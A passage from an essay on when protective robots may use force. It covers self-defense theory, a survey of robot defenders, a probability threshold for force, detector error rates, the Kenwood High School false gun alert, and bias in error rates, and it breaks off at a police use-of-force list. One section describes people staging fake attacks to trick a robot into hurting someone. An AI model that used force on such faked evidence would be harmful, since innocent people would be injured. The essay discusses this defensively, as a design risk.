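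AutoRT's designers avoided the contradiction by dropping the ban on inaction, so the robot no longer has to protect the user. A designer could instead tell the robot to minimize total injury. The robot could then hurt one attacker to prevent a murder. But if five people were beating a man, and it could stop them only by injuring each of them just as badly, it would have to let them continue. Cooney and colleagues consider a similar gang attack and conclude the opposite, that extra attackers make it more desirable to help the victim. Most people would agree. An acceptable rule for a protective machine has to distinguish attackers from victims, which Asimov's law does not do.

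### Why it is permissible to harm an attacker

In her influential article *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson rejected the view that force against an attacker is permissible because he deserves it. A private person has no authority to punish, and if desert were the reason, a victim could kill her attacker even when she did not need to.

Thomson describes three cases of self-defense. In the first, a man who has long hated a woman drives a truck at her in a meadow. She cannot outrun it, but she has an anti-tank gun and can blow up the truck with him in it. In the second, the driver is not to blame, because a villain has injected him with a drug that makes him temporarily insane. In the third, the victim is lying on her deck when a villain pushes a fat man off the cliff above. He will crush her and survive unless she shifts her awning, which would send him past the deck to his death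 on the road below. Thomson thinks the victim may save herself in all three cases. If so, the permission cannot depend on the other person being guilty or having done anything.

Her own explanation is about rights. Everyone normally has a right not to be killed, and the argument is meant to show how someone can come to lack it:

1. The victim has a right that this person not kill her.
2. If he kills her, he will violate that right, whether or not he is to blame.
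3. He will kill her unless she kills him.
4. So, in these circumstances, he has no right that she not kill him.

A bystander keeps his right not to be killed, because he is not about to violate anyone else's. The victim may not turn a runaway trolley onto him, use him as a shield, or knock him off a narrow bridge as she flees.

Critics attack the second step. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) reports the objection that a boulder or a charging tiger cannot violate a right, since morality places no constraints on either, and that the falling man has no more control over where he lands than a boulder has. McMahan bases his own account on responsibility. He calls a person "liable" to harm if that person has acted in such a way that harming them would not wrong them. Liability differs from desert because deserving to die gives others a reason to kill someone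 even when nobody needs to die, whereas liability to defensive killing does not.

A person can be liable without being to blame. In McMahan's example, a careful driver with a well-maintained car loses control through a freak accident and veers toward a pedestrian. He chose to drive for his own purposes, knowing that driving carried a tiny risk to others. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may therefore kill him to save herself. The falling man made no such choice, so he is not liable.

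### What changes when a machine does the harming

In criminal law, defense of others depends partly on what the defender believed, and a robot may have no beliefs. Thomson's account avoids this difficulty because it makes the permissibility of force depend on facts about the attacker and the victim. She denies that a person's intentions affect what he may do. In her example, Alfred wants to hasten his sick wife's death and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson argues that he may give it to her, however wicked his reason. If she is right, a robot's lack of good intentions does not make it wrong to use the robot.

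The moral question is whether people may build and switch on a robot that defends someone by force, because permission, strictly speaking, does not apply to the robot itself any more than to an awning. On Thomson's account, an attacker who has no right against being stopped by force cannot complain merely because a machine applied it.

McMahan's account would be harder to build into a machine than Thomson's. If a man with severe dementia attacks his wife with a kitchen knife, Thomson's theory permits a robot to use force against him simply because he will otherwise kill her. Under McMahan's, the robot would also have to establish whether he is responsible for his actions, which a camera cannot show. If he is not responsible, he keeps his right against harm, and force against him must instead be justified as the lesser evil. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Self-Defense*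 (2026), that justification holds only when the harm prevented is much greater than the harm done, and many people think the injured person is then owed compensation. It would easily cover bruising the husband's wrist to save his wife's life, but not killing him, since one life would be lost to save one.

Philosophers' disagreement about innocent attackers matters a great deal for an armed robot but very little for one that can only block or hold people.

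McMahan's theory also has an uncomfortable result for owners. Someone who switches on a protective robot, knowing that it occasionally mistakes a helper for an attacker, is in much the same position as the careful driver. If the daughter's robot were about to kill the paramedic it shoved, and he could reach the off switch only by knocking her down, McMahan's reasoning suggests that he could do so without wronging her, however careful she had been. Her father would not be liable, because he did not choose the robot.

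The philosopher Jonathan Quong disagrees with McMahan about the driver. He thinks careful driving benefits people so much overall that nobody has a right to have others refrain from it. Owners of protective robots could use this argument only if the robots also benefited people overall, including the strangers who have to live near them, and nobody has shown that yet.

### Does a rescuer need the victim's permission?

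Thomson thinks that the fact that allows a victim to kill her attacker also allows anyone else to kill him in her defense. She calls this fact "entirely impersonal", since the attacker lacks a right not to be killed, no matter who kills him. Cécile Fabre, who writes on the ethics of war, thinks the right to use force belongs to the victim first, and that a rescuer has it only if the victim transfers it. In an ordinary rescue the victim wants help, so both views allow the rescuer to use force. If she refuses help, Thomson's view still allows it, but Fabre's does not.

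Thomson herself gives refusal some weight. She says a rescuer can be guilty of "barging in", because people should sometimes fight their own battles even if they lose, though this stops applying well before anyone's life is at stake. Others give refusal more weight. David Clark argues that a victim who turns down protection restores the attacker's right not to be harmed by a rescuer. Jonathan Parry argues that a rescuer cannot justify hurting someone by citing a benefit the victim does not want. Seth Lazar replies that the victim's life has a value that anyone may protect, even if she refuses protection.

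This problem would be harder for a household robot, because it may have several people to protect. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a man who is beating his five adult children. Four of them competently refuse help and one asks for it. Most people think a neighbor may step in, since protecting the one is enough to justify force against the father. Likewise, a robot should not treat one family member's "leave him alone" as binding on the rest.

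Refusals of rescue raise a different problem when the rescue would kill a bystander. Suppose an attacker is sawing through the cable of an elevator with five people inside. Only a grenade will stop him, but it will also kill an innocent person nearby. Suppose also that saving five people would justify that death but saving four would not. Parry counts only the people who have not refused rescue, so a single refusal would rule out the grenade. Helen Frowe, another leading writer on defensive killing, would permit the grenade as long as some of the victims have not refused. Parry's view is the safer one to give a machine, because the bystander has had no say.

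Rescue may also be a duty. Fabre argues that people must defend an innocent victim from a culpable attacker if doing so would not burden them excessively. For a human passer-by the burden is often excessive, because he could be stabbed. A robot cannot be killed, so its makers and owners cannot use that risk to excuse its failure to help. Cooney and colleagues wonder whether a victim might sue the maker of a robot vacuum cleaner that went on cleaning during an attack and drowned out her cries for help. Expecting the vacuum cleaner to fight would be absurd, but it could stop and call the police. A duty to rescue is most plausible for actions like these, which burden almost no one.

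### May a robot take its user's side?

Quong agrees with McMahan that the falling man is not liable, but thinks the woman on the deck may kill him anyway, because people have an agent-relative prerogative to give their own lives extra weight. This prerogative may extend to her parents or her husband, but a stranger has no such reason to prefer her life to the falling man's. The falling man has this prerogative too, so he may fight back.

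It is not obvious whether a robot would share its user's prerogative to favor her own life. If she presses a button that moves the awning, she uses that prerogative herself. If her robot moves the awning while she sleeps, nobody is favoring her life at that moment, although she may have bought the robot to protect her. Thomson dislikes the whole idea of such a prerogative. She points out that if it covers the people we love, there might be nobody permitted to defend a man who is too boring to be loved. With robots, only people who could afford one could have innocent people harmed in their favor. Cooney and colleagues also worry that the owners of such robots might come mostly from some economic and ethnic groups.

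Robots that are partial to their own users would also endanger each other's users. Suppose two neighbors run into each other in a dark hallway, and each has a robot that classifies the other neighbor as an attacker. If each robot had a prerogative to put its own user first, both robots would be permitted to injure an innocent person and would have no reason to stop.

A robot can reasonably favor its user when choosing whom to protect, as a bodyguard does, but it should not give a stranger's rights less weight. If the user started the attack, the robot should not fight for him at all. In Thomson's example, a man driving a truck at a woman may not shoot back when she defends herself with an anti-tank gun, even though she will otherwise kill him, because he lost his right to object by driving at her. A rescuer's justification comes from the same facts, so a robot would have none for helping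 him.

### Proportionality toward attackers and toward bystanders

McMahan divides the moral version of proportionality into two tests. Narrow proportionality limits the harm a defender may do to someone who is liable to some harm, and wide proportionality limits the harm to people who are not liable to any. If a man throws a grenade that stops his attacker and also injures a passer-by, the harm to the attacker has to pass the narrow test and the harm to the passer-by has to pass the wide test.

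The wide test is far stricter. Killing one bystander is proportionate only if it saves a considerably larger number of people, and Thomson thinks that outside war it is never permissible to kill one person to save another. Most protective machines will have a single user, so killing or maiming a bystander to save that user could almost never be justified, no matter how vicious the attack.

This restricts escape as well as fighting. An automated car might save its passenger from a gunman by driving off along a crowded sidewalk. The car would be treating the pedestrians as Thomson's fleeing victim treats the man on the bridge, even though nobody would be aiming at them, so it would have to find another way out or stay put.

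The narrow test permits much more force, and some philosophers think it permits too much. If a gang is trying to kill one innocent person, it seems proportionate to kill several of them. Frances Kamm argues that the defender should compare the threatened wrong with what he does to each attacker individually, and that if the harm to each is proportionate, the total does not matter. Many people find it hard to accept that there is no upper limit, especially when some of the attackers are only partly to blame. Under Kamm's test, a robot protecting its user from a mob could injure a great many people, as long as the harm to each was proportionate.

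Philosophers also disagree about whether an attacker's blameworthiness should affect how much force is permissible. McMahan thinks that an attacker with a partial excuse is liable to less harm than one with none. Quong finds this implausible. In his example, Frank is mildly drunk because his friends secretly gave him alcohol, Gary is sober, and each threatens to assault a man in a bar in the same way. Quong says it would be strange if the victim were allowed to harm Gary more than Frank. If Quong is right, a machine can base its response on the danger without judging how blameworthy the attacker is, which would make it considerably easier to design. Drunkenness could still matter, though, because a drunk man may be easier to stop by gentler means.

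### Must a machine wait longer because it has no life to lose?

Human defenders may act early partly because they could be killed while they wait. A robot has no life to lose, so it seems it should accept damage and wait longer. Retter (2024) develops this argument in *Should military robots designed to evacuate injured soldiers from the battlefield carry small arms*. Armies are developing machines that carry wounded soldiers to safety. The laws of war forbid attacks on medics and their patients, but such attacks happen, so medics may carry small arms to defend themselves and the people in their care. Retter would let autonomous rescue robots do the same under tighter conditions. Because a robot is durable and has no drive to preserve itself, it can put itself between the patient and the gunfire, wait until somebody shoots, and fire back only when highly certain that the attack is unlawful.

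The moral requirement of necessity supports her. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out one influential view, on which a defender must choose the option that does the least harm, but harm to a liable attacker counts for less than harm to anyone else. Suppose a victim on a ledge can save his life either by pushing his attacker off, which will break the attacker's leg, or by jumping, which will break his own arm. He may push, although a broken leg is worse than a broken arm, because harm to the attacker counts for less. If a robot were on the ledge instead, it should jump if its user is safe either way, because a broken mechanical arm injures nobody and costs its owner only money.

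Joanna Firth and Quong reach a similar conclusion by considering the attacker's rights. They think even a guilty attacker keeps a "humanitarian" right not to suffer serious harm when others can avoid harming him with little sacrifice. For a robot defending only itself, the sacrifice is nearly always small.

The argument weakens once the user is in danger, because then waiting also puts a life at risk. If a man with a knife is crossing the room and the robot can stand in his way, it loses nothing by waiting for him to strike, and he may only be returning the knife to the kitchen. If he already has the user by the hair, waiting two seconds may kill her. A gunman across a parking lot is harder to classify. Retter's robot would let him fire first, which works if the robot can stop the bullet, but otherwise the first shot may hit the patient.

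The chance of success matters too. Suppose killing an attacker would save the victim nine times out of ten, while breaking his arm would save her only one time in ten. Most people think the defender may kill. If breaking the arm would work seven times in ten, they become less sure. A robot can often improve the odds of the milder option because it can risk damage that a person would avoid, for example by grabbing a blade. But this does not make the two options equally safe for the user, and she has good reason to object if her robot puts her at greater risk to spare the person trying to kill her.

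Retter argues that a rescue robot should be able to defend itself even when it is carrying nobody, because it may save other soldiers later. Philosophers discuss a case that supports this argument, in which a woman is about to save a stranger's life when someone attacks her. The attack will only break her finger, but it will also prevent the rescue. It seems that she may use more force than a broken finger alone would justify, though how much more is disputed. Likewise, someone who smashes a robot on its way to a bleeding patient threatens the patient as well as the machine. The argument is weaker when nobody currently needs rescue, because the robot would be shooting someone for the sake of people it might never save.

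Designers also decide in advance what force will be necessary. In another case from the literature, a victim destroys his own Taser and can then stop his attacker only with a gun. Most people doubt that he can plead necessity, and they also doubt it if he instead deliberately left the Taser at home that morning. A company that gives a robot a gun but no loudspeaker has done something similar. Retter wants rescue robots to have ways of communicating and non-lethal options, and Cooney and colleagues list possibilities such as nets, sticky foam, dazzling lights and loud noise. A maker doesn't have to fit every conceivable device, but it has years to prepare a machine that has nothing to fear, so it has much less excuse than a frightened person for providing only one way to respond.

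### Does a machine's decision to harm someone violate his dignity?

Some critics object to machines choosing whom to harm, even when the person is liable and the force is necessary and proportionate. Christof Heyns, a South African human-rights lawyer, gave this objection its best-known form while he was the United Nations' investigator of unlawful killings. In a 2013 report on lethal autonomous robots, and in later work on policing, he argued that a human should decide whether to use deadly force and take responsibility for the decision. On this view, a machine that selects a person by calculation treats him as an object, and he has no human to appeal to.

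One reply is that human violence is often no more respectful. A panicking guard who empties his pistol into an intruder hasn't considered the value of the man's life, and an artillery crew never sees the people it kills. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer Heyns, because the guard could have stopped to think and we blame him for not doing so.

A better reply is that an attacker, unlike a soldier targeted by a drone, can usually end the danger by letting go of his victim. Because the robot's response depends on his choice, it treats him as someone who can choose. The victim has dignity too. Retter argues that stopping an unlawful attack on a wounded soldier respects the soldier's worth, particularly when he is too badly hurt to protect himself. If no human can arrive in time, a rule against machine force leaves the victim to suffer a worse indignity than the one it spares the attacker.

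These replies work only for real attackers. Someone the robot has mistaken for an attacker can't end the danger by stopping, because he isn't attacking anyone, and he has the greatest need to plead with somebody who can understand him. Cooney and colleagues report that Peter Asaro, a philosopher who advises against designing robots to use violent force on people at all, also says a machine would have to make special allowance for people who are deaf, blind or mentally ill. A deaf man, for example, may keep walking because he can't hear a spoken warning.

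The dignity objection is persuasive against machines that kill, because death cannot be reversed and ends any chance of hearing the target's side. It is much weaker against a machine that shuts a door or holds someone's wrist, if a person can quickly take over. Cooney and colleagues imagine such a case in 2044, in which a building's humanoid robot custodian pushes back a man with a knife and holds him. The robot acts by itself because there is no time to ask, but moments later the police take control of it and speak to the man through it.

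### What people in Japan and the United States find acceptable

Cooney and colleagues surveyed 304 people in Japan and 307 in the United States about robot defenders. Each participant watched eight animated videos in random order and rated how acceptable they found the defender's actions on a scale from 1 to 7. Every video lasted eight seconds and showed one figure attacking another and a third arriving to stop the attack.

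In three of the videos, a human attacker and the defender both used non-lethal force (pushing). The defender was a human, a humanoid robot or an autonomous vehicle. In two more, the attacker was a humanoid robot, and a human or another robot pushed it away. In the last three, a human attacker used lethal force, and a humanoid robot shot, pushed or disarmed him.

Participants mostly accepted robot defenders. The only average below the neutral midpoint was the Japanese rating of the vehicle. Overall, participants found the vehicle and the robot that shot its target least acceptable, and the robots that pushed or disarmed a deadly attacker most acceptable. People in both countries rated disarming or pushing such an attacker above shooting him.

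Japanese participants preferred a human defender to a humanoid robot, and the robot to the vehicle. Americans also disliked the vehicle but showed no significant preference between the human and the humanoid. They were more accepting than the Japanese of the robot that shot, and less accepting of the robots that pushed or disarmed a deadly attacker. Across all eight videos combined, the difference between the countries was not statistically significant.

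The preference for mild force fits the moral theories well. Viewers who saw one robot stop a deadly attacker with a push had reason to think that another robot did not need to shoot. But the survey cannot show that people object specifically to robots shooting, because no video showed a human defender shooting anyone. The low rating may reflect a dislike of shooting by anyone. The result for the vehicle is similarly uncertain, because it appeared only in a video with a non-lethal attack, and some viewers may have thought a car was too dangerous to use against a man who was pushing someone.

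The comparison between countries is even less reliable. An agency recruited the Japanese participants, while the Americans came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About half the Japanese group were women, but fewer than a third of the Americans were, and the researchers note that men tend to be more favorable to firearms and the use of force. After removing invalid answers, which made up nearly a fifth of the American sample, they kept 299 Japanese responses and 249 American ones.

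The videos also left out most of what makes robot defense controversial. The attacker was always obvious, and no robot hit the wrong person. The researchers did not compare autonomous robots with remote-controlled ones. They recommend that future studies do so and also test how people react when a robot tries to help and fails. They cite an earlier study by Gallimore and colleagues, in which a large sentry robot guarded a checkpoint with a strobe light. Participants preferred to see the robot in a military setting rather than a public one, even though its only weapon was the light. Approval of a cartoon robot that makes no mistakes is weak evidence that people would want a real one in their apartment building.

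### When robot defense could be permissible

Cooney and colleagues end with their own conditions for permissible robot defense. The robot must detect an attack that is happening or imminent and that nobody can handle without force. Intervening must seem likely to result in less harm than doing nothing. The robot must also be confident enough in its ability to understand what is happening and to stop the attack.

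The first condition closely follows the law's requirements of imminence and necessity. The second needs revision because it would have the robot add up everyone's injuries, weighting them equally. The robot would then have to abandon the man whom five people are beating, although the researchers think his case for help is especially strong. It might also let the robot seriously injure a bystander whenever the user stood to suffer slightly more. A better version would give less weight to harm to attackers, within the limits of narrow proportionality, and would allow serious harm to bystanders only to prevent something far worse. The conditions should also rule out force when the victim freely refuses help. The researchers leave this out of their conditions, though they recognize elsewhere that a victim of domestic violence may not want help for fear of reprisals.

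The third condition has no counterpart in the theories of Thomson and McMahan, who mostly stipulate the facts of their cases. Thomson's victim knows that the truck will kill her, whereas a robot would have only an estimate. Cooney and colleagues do not say how much confidence is enough.

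## How sure must a machine be before it uses force?

Courts ask whether a human defender's belief was reasonable, but they do not say how probable the attack had to be. The designer of a protective machine has to be more exact, because software turns images and sounds into scores and somebody must choose the score at which the machine acts. The right score depends on how bad it would be to leave the victim of a real attack undefended, and how bad it would be to hurt an innocent person when there is no attack.

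### Weighing the two mistakes

A simple calculation needs six quantities:

- p is the probability that the attack is real.
- H is the harm the victim will suffer if nobody intervenes.
- s is the share of that harm that force would avert.
- T is the harm that force would do to the target.
- w is the weight on harm to a real attacker. It is normally below 1, because harm to an attacker counts for less.
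- k is the weight on harm to an innocent person. It is 1 if a stranger's injury counts the same as the user's, and higher if injuring a stranger is worse than failing to protect the user.

If the machine does nothing, the expected harm is pH. If it uses force against a real attacker, the victim still suffers (1 − s)H and the attacker's injury adds wT. If it uses force by mistake, an innocent person's injury adds kT. Force therefore does less weighted harm than inaction when

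p[(1 − s)H + wT] + (1 − p)kT < pH

which rearranges to

p > kT / (sH + (k − w)T)

Suppose the attacker threatens to kill, so H is 100, and suppose s is 0.8 and w is 0.2. A shove that does 5 units of harm then requires a probability of about 6% if k is 1, and 39% if k is 10. Deadly force, with T at 100, requires 62.5% if k is 1, and 94% if k is 10. The choice of k is a moral judgment about how much risk strangers should bear for the user's sake, so no experiment can determine its correct value.

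T also depends on the target. A shove that would only annoy a young man could break an old man's hip. If that raises T to 50, the machine has to be 88% sure when k is 10.

The formula already contains a version of proportionality. If the attacker threatens only a punch, with H at 10, the probability required for deadly force exceeds 100%, so shooting him would not be justified even if the machine were certain of the attack.

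### Comparing force with milder means

The formula compares force only with doing nothing, but necessity also requires comparing it with every milder option. In the example above, the shove and the shot each avert 80% of the harm, so shooting would be wrong at any probability. The figures of 62.5% and 94% matter only when no milder option would work.

In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2012) worked out how to make this comparison when the defender is unsure what will work. He judges necessity by the evidence available to the defender, not by all the facts. Suppose a man shoots an attacker, with no way of knowing that a hidden button under his desk would raise a barrier between them. Lazar thinks the shot can still be necessary. If all the facts counted, killing would almost never be necessary, since a defender who knew exactly where to aim could nearly always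 disable an attacker without killing her. This standard is harder for a robot to meet than for the man at the desk, because designers can give the robot a complete list of the doors, alarms and barriers it controls.

Lazar then supposes that the defender has a 0.5 chance of stopping the attacker by disarming her, which would break her rib, and a 0.9 chance by shooting her dead. A rule requiring the least harmful option that might work would make him try to disarm her, however much better his odds were with shooting. A rule allowing him the best odds that proportionality permits would let him kill her even if disarming her had a 0.85 chance of success. Lazar rejects both rules and asks instead whether the extra protection for the victim justifies the extra risk of harm to everyone else.

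The formula can compare the two options if s and T stand for the differences between them. Here the broken rib counts as 10 units of harm and death as 100. If the attack is certainly real, shooting gives the victim 40 more units of protection and adds 18 weighted units of harm to the attacker, so it passes. If disarming had a 0.85 chance of success, shooting would add only 5 units of protection and would fail. When the attack is in doubt, a machine would have to be 80% sure it is real before shooting rather than disarming if k is 1, and 98% sure if k is 10.

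The machine could also wait. Suppose that asking a question would reveal the truth, but the delay would cut the share of harm that a shove could avert from 80% to 70%. With k at 10, a shove is better than doing nothing if the machine is at least 39% sure, but it should ask first unless it is already more than 83% sure.

The formula also omits injuries to bystanders, which Lazar counts under necessity, and the chance that a shove will provoke a worse attack. It sorts targets into attackers and innocent people, which does not suit a fight that both sides wanted.

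### Rare attacks and frequent alarms

Most of the people a protective machine sees are not attacking anyone. Suppose that one encounter in 100,000 is an attack, and that a detector correctly classifies 99% of attacks and 99% of innocent encounters. Over 100,000 encounters, it would almost certainly catch the one attack and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 0.1% of its alarms would be real attacks. At these rates, a household robot that watched thirty encounters a day would raise about two false alarms a week and see about one real attack every nine years.

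The machine therefore needs more evidence before it acts. The strength of evidence is how many times more often it occurs in attacks than in innocent encounters. An alarm from this detector has a strength of 99, because it sounds in 99% of attacks and 1% of innocent encounters. The table gives the strength of further evidence each response would require after the first alarm.

| Response | Weight on an innocent target (k) | Probability needed | Strength of further evidence needed |
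|---|---|---|---|
| Shove | 1 | 6% | 64 |
| Shove | 10 | 39% | 640 |
| Deadly force | 1 | 62.5% | 1,700 |
| Deadly force | 10 | 94% | 17,000 |

If k is 1, a second detector as good as the original would be enough for a shove. If k is 10, deadly force would require three more detectors, all sounding the alarm. This assumes that the detectors err independently, which they seldom do. Two cameras that film the same shiny object from the same side will probably both misidentify it as a knife.

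A call for help from the user may be more useful than another camera. If one in ten such calls came during a real attack, a single alarm from the same detector would raise the probability of an attack to 92%.

Milder responses can start much earlier because they do little harm to innocent people. Turning a camera towards the scene has a T close to zero. Asking whether everyone is all right might count as 0.01 and stop one attack in ten. With k at 1, the machine can ask at a probability of about 0.1%, which a single alarm provides. The answer gives it more evidence, and if nothing is wrong, it can apologize and leave. Cooney and colleagues also suggest emergency messages, sirens, a fearful expression on the robot's face, and attempts to calm, distract or obstruct the attacker.

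Reversible responses still need some care. Locking a door can trap the victim with the attacker, and calling the police can bring armed officers to the scene.

### A bag of chips in Baltimore County

On October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Maryland after football practice. Omnilert's software, which searches the school system's camera footage for guns, flagged something in his hand. According to Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and canceled it. The principal missed the cancellation and at 7:17 reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

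The students sued in November 2026. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) gives their account, in which eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed all four. One officer thanked them for not running away, since "that would have been a real problem." A frightened teenager might well have run, and a machine, like an officer, could mistake that for a sign of guilt.

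The lawsuit also alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). With that figure as p, the formula would allow a shove at either value of k, and deadly force if k were 1. But the figure was the probability of a gun, not of an attack, and guards and plainclothes officers also carry guns. It may not have been accurate even for guns. A 90% score is reliable only if nine out of ten scenes with that score contain one.

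Maryland's inspector general for education found that Omnilert's monitoring service had filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts the service passed on to schools over two years, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. Together, the figures suggest that fewer than one flagged object in 2,500 required notifying the police. The lawsuit treats the second figure as an error rate above 99%, but Matthews points out that not all the other alerts were errors, because some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Even so, alerts like these can justify a closer look but not the use of force.

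Human review worked at Kenwood until someone bypassed it. A machine that used force as soon as the alert went out would have hurt Allen up to two minutes before anyone canceled the alert. But two minutes is far too long to wait during a stabbing, so review protects innocent people mainly when the machine can do something harmless in the meantime. A machine that calls the police should count the harm officers might do as part of T. It should also tell the police how unsure it is and make sure any cancellation reaches them.

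Other schools have had false alarms like Kenwood's. Another Omnilert alert brought police to nearby Parkville High School that November, and they found no weapon (Hoodline, 2025). A Pennsylvania high school turned off a detector that uses Wi-Fi signals because it kept mistaking everyday items for weapons, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). But Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, cites a district where an AI system identified six real firearms. Finding those guns may be worth many false alarms if each one leads only to a second look.

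### Play-fighting and hidden weapons

Detectors do much better in published tests than these incidents might suggest. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke, 2026) compared several AI systems on 799 video clips, 499 of them violent. The best system reached an F1 score of 0.968, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of violent clips found. If its errors were evenly split between missed violence and false alarms, it wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless clips. If one encounter in 100,000 were an attack, that rate would produce more than 5,000 false alarms for each attack. The clips also came mostly from films and online videos, and few were borderline.

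Some of this success may have little to do with violence. Ganesh (2026), in *What Do Interaction Representations Actually Measure?*, cut videos of attacks off before the attack began and tested whether detectors could still tell them from ordinary videos. On two standard collections, the detectors kept between 39% and 91% of their above-chance ability to tell them apart. They may have picked up real warning signs, such as one person closing in on another. But one of the shortened videos contained only a title card, and another had a website's watermark on every frame, which the ordinary surveillance footage lacked. A robot in a home won't have cues like these. In one collection, none of the methods could reliably detect four of the 15 attacks.

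Surveillance footage is also harder to interpret than film. In *Human Activity Recognition Method for Moderate Violence Detection*, Aparicio Borjas, Nieto and colleagues (2026) built a detector for pushing. Its precision on high-angle recordings from real street cameras was 0.72, so 28 of every 100 alarms were wrong.

Even people find it difficult to tell play-fighting from real violence. Mokhtari and colleagues told their human reviewers to answer "Unsure" if they could not decide, and gave ambiguous play-fighting as an example. A protective machine also needs an "Unsure" option, paired with a mild response. The written rules for *QVAD* (2026), another AI system for finding violence in video, classify sports and training without harm as normal and martial arts "causing harm" as violence. They also instruct the system to ignore where the footage came from and judge only the action. This may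 work for sorting recordings, but a protective machine has to decide before the harm occurs, and context is often its best evidence. If two brothers wrestle on the carpet every evening, they are probably playing tonight too. The same rules list "violent restraint" as abuse, which could easily cover a paramedic holding down a patient.

Abuse at home may be especially hard to detect. Mokhtari and colleagues tested an automatic sound detector on incidents that their reviewers had recognized partly by sound. It picked up a violence-related noise in 76% of the shooting segments but only 11% of the abuse segments. When the researchers' definition of a threat included giving orders, their software also labeled 715 lines of speech as threats, many of them ordinary commands. Restricting the definition to threats of violence cut the number to 129.

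A machine can detect a weapon that isn't there or miss a real one. In one design that Mokhtari and colleagues tested, false weapon detections caused eight of the 13 false alarms they examined. The system had looked up the detections without reading the scene descriptions that made them implausible. An attacker can also hide a gun under his coat or paint it to look like a toy. Matthews describes a lawsuit alleging that Omnilert's software was running at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 but did not identify a student's handgun before he opened fire and killed a 16-year-old girl. No court has ruled on the claim. If a machine detects no weapon, it should become only slightly more confident that there is none.

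### Attacks staged for the machine

People can also cause false alarms on purpose. A man who wants his neighbor hurt could grab the neighbor's sleeve and scream for help so that the robot uses force on the neighbor. An abuser could get the robot to restrain his victim by shouting for help first. Teenagers might stage a fight just to film the robot's response.

The calculation for further evidence depends on innocent encounters rarely looking like attacks, which isn't true if people stage attacks. Someone who stages an attack supplies whatever evidence the machine is looking for, so more evidence of the same kind doesn't help. If staged attacks are as common as real ones and convincing enough to pass every check, the probability that an attack is real can't rise above 50%, however many detectors agree. That is too low for deadly force even if k is 1, though it is enough for a shove if k is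 10. If staged attacks are only a tenth as common as real ones, the probability can reach 91%, which is still too low for deadly force if k is 10.

How often people stage attacks will depend on what they can get the machine to do. Few would bother if it only turned on the lights, but if it breaks arms, anyone nearby could use it to hurt someone. Designers should therefore allow for more deception when they give a machine stronger responses. They can also look for evidence that is hard to fake, such as a code word known only to the user or a recording of how the quarrel began.

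Stepping between the two people is a good response to this problem because it works whether or not the attack is real. An innocent target will usually be glad to get away. If a real attacker backs off too, the machine no longer needs to use force.

### Unequal error rates

Allen is Black, and his family suspected that race played a part in the alarm. The Banner reported that Maryland's inspector general for education found no bias, because the software looks only at objects and does not consider race or gender. The inspector general concluded that the position and angle of the student's hand had triggered the alert. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, remained skeptical about using the technology on dark-skinned people, and he asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white.

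The inspector general's reason doesn't settle the matter, because software that receives no information about race can still make more mistakes about some people than others. For example, its cameras may handle the contrast between a dark hand and a shiny bag badly. To find out, investigators would have to compare how often the software raises false alarms about unarmed students from different groups. They would also have to study the people who decide how to respond to alerts, since their errors may be unequal even if the software's are not.

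Unequal error rates do harm in two ways. Suppose a detector raises false alarms about 2% of innocent people in one group and 1% in another. Innocent people in the first group are twice as likely to face a false alarm, and each alarm is weaker evidence of an attack. After an alarm, the probability of a real attack is about 0.05% for the first group and 0.1% for the second, so the machine should have twice as much further evidence before it uses force on someone in the first group. If it requires the same score for everyone, it will use force on people in that group with less reason. Reducing the detector's errors is a better remedy than setting a separate score for each group, which would require the machine to classify people by race.

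### Should anyone fix the weights in advance?

Lazar gives a reason to distrust any formula of this kind. He considers several thresholds for necessity and finds counterexamples to each. Replacing "equally effective" with "similarly effective", for instance, only moves the problem to the boundary of what counts as similar. He concludes that necessity calls for an "unstructured tradeoff" between the risks a defender averts and the risks he inflicts. A fixed w of 0.2 illustrates the problem, because it gives the same weight to harming a hired killer as to harming a confused husband with dementia.

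This is convincing as an account of morality, but a machine makes some tradeoff whether or not anyone writes it down. If designers leave the tradeoff to an AI model's judgment, the weights it applies will be implicit in its behavior, may change from one situation to the next, and will be hard to challenge. If designers publish the weights instead, neighbors and legislators can at least argue about whether k should be 1 or 10.

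A threshold can also serve as a minimum requirement rather than a complete test of necessity. The machine would never use that level of force if its confidence fell below the threshold. Even if its confidence was high enough, it would still have to consider milder means and could always hold back. This rule would leave some real victims unprotected. With a minimum of 94% for deadly force, a machine that was 90% sure someone was about to be killed would not shoot, even though it would be right about the attack in nine out of ten such cases.

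Lazar's work offers some support for accepting that consequence. He argues that doubt about whether a threat is real or unjustified makes the necessity requirement stricter, giving more weight to the harm the defender might do and less to the harm he might prevent. In an extreme case, the defender may have to surrender or rely on nonviolent means that will probably fail. Lazar contrasts a person under attack, who can usually see who is threatening her and that the attack is unprovoked, with a soldier, who has poor information about both the threat and the people he is shooting at. A robot that comes upon two people struggling is often closer to the soldier's position.

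Lazar thinks a more permissive standard of necessity must apply in war, because under the strict standard soldiers could almost never kill, and wars that seem justified would be nearly impossible to fight. There is no similar reason to apply a more permissive standard to household robots. If the strict standard means that they may almost never use deadly force, they can still call for help, stand in the way and pull an attacker off.

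## Can police rules on force guide a protective machine?

Police departments have spent decades writing rules for people who must decide quickly, and with poor information, whether to use force to protect somebody else. These rules are the closest we have to what the designer of a protective machine needs. But they were written for officers, who have legal powers that no household robot has and who can die on the job.

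### From presence to lethal force

A use-of-force continuum is a police guideline that matches levels of resistance to permitted levels of force. The National Institute of Justice's *The Use-of-Force Continuum* (2009) gives a typical example with five levels:

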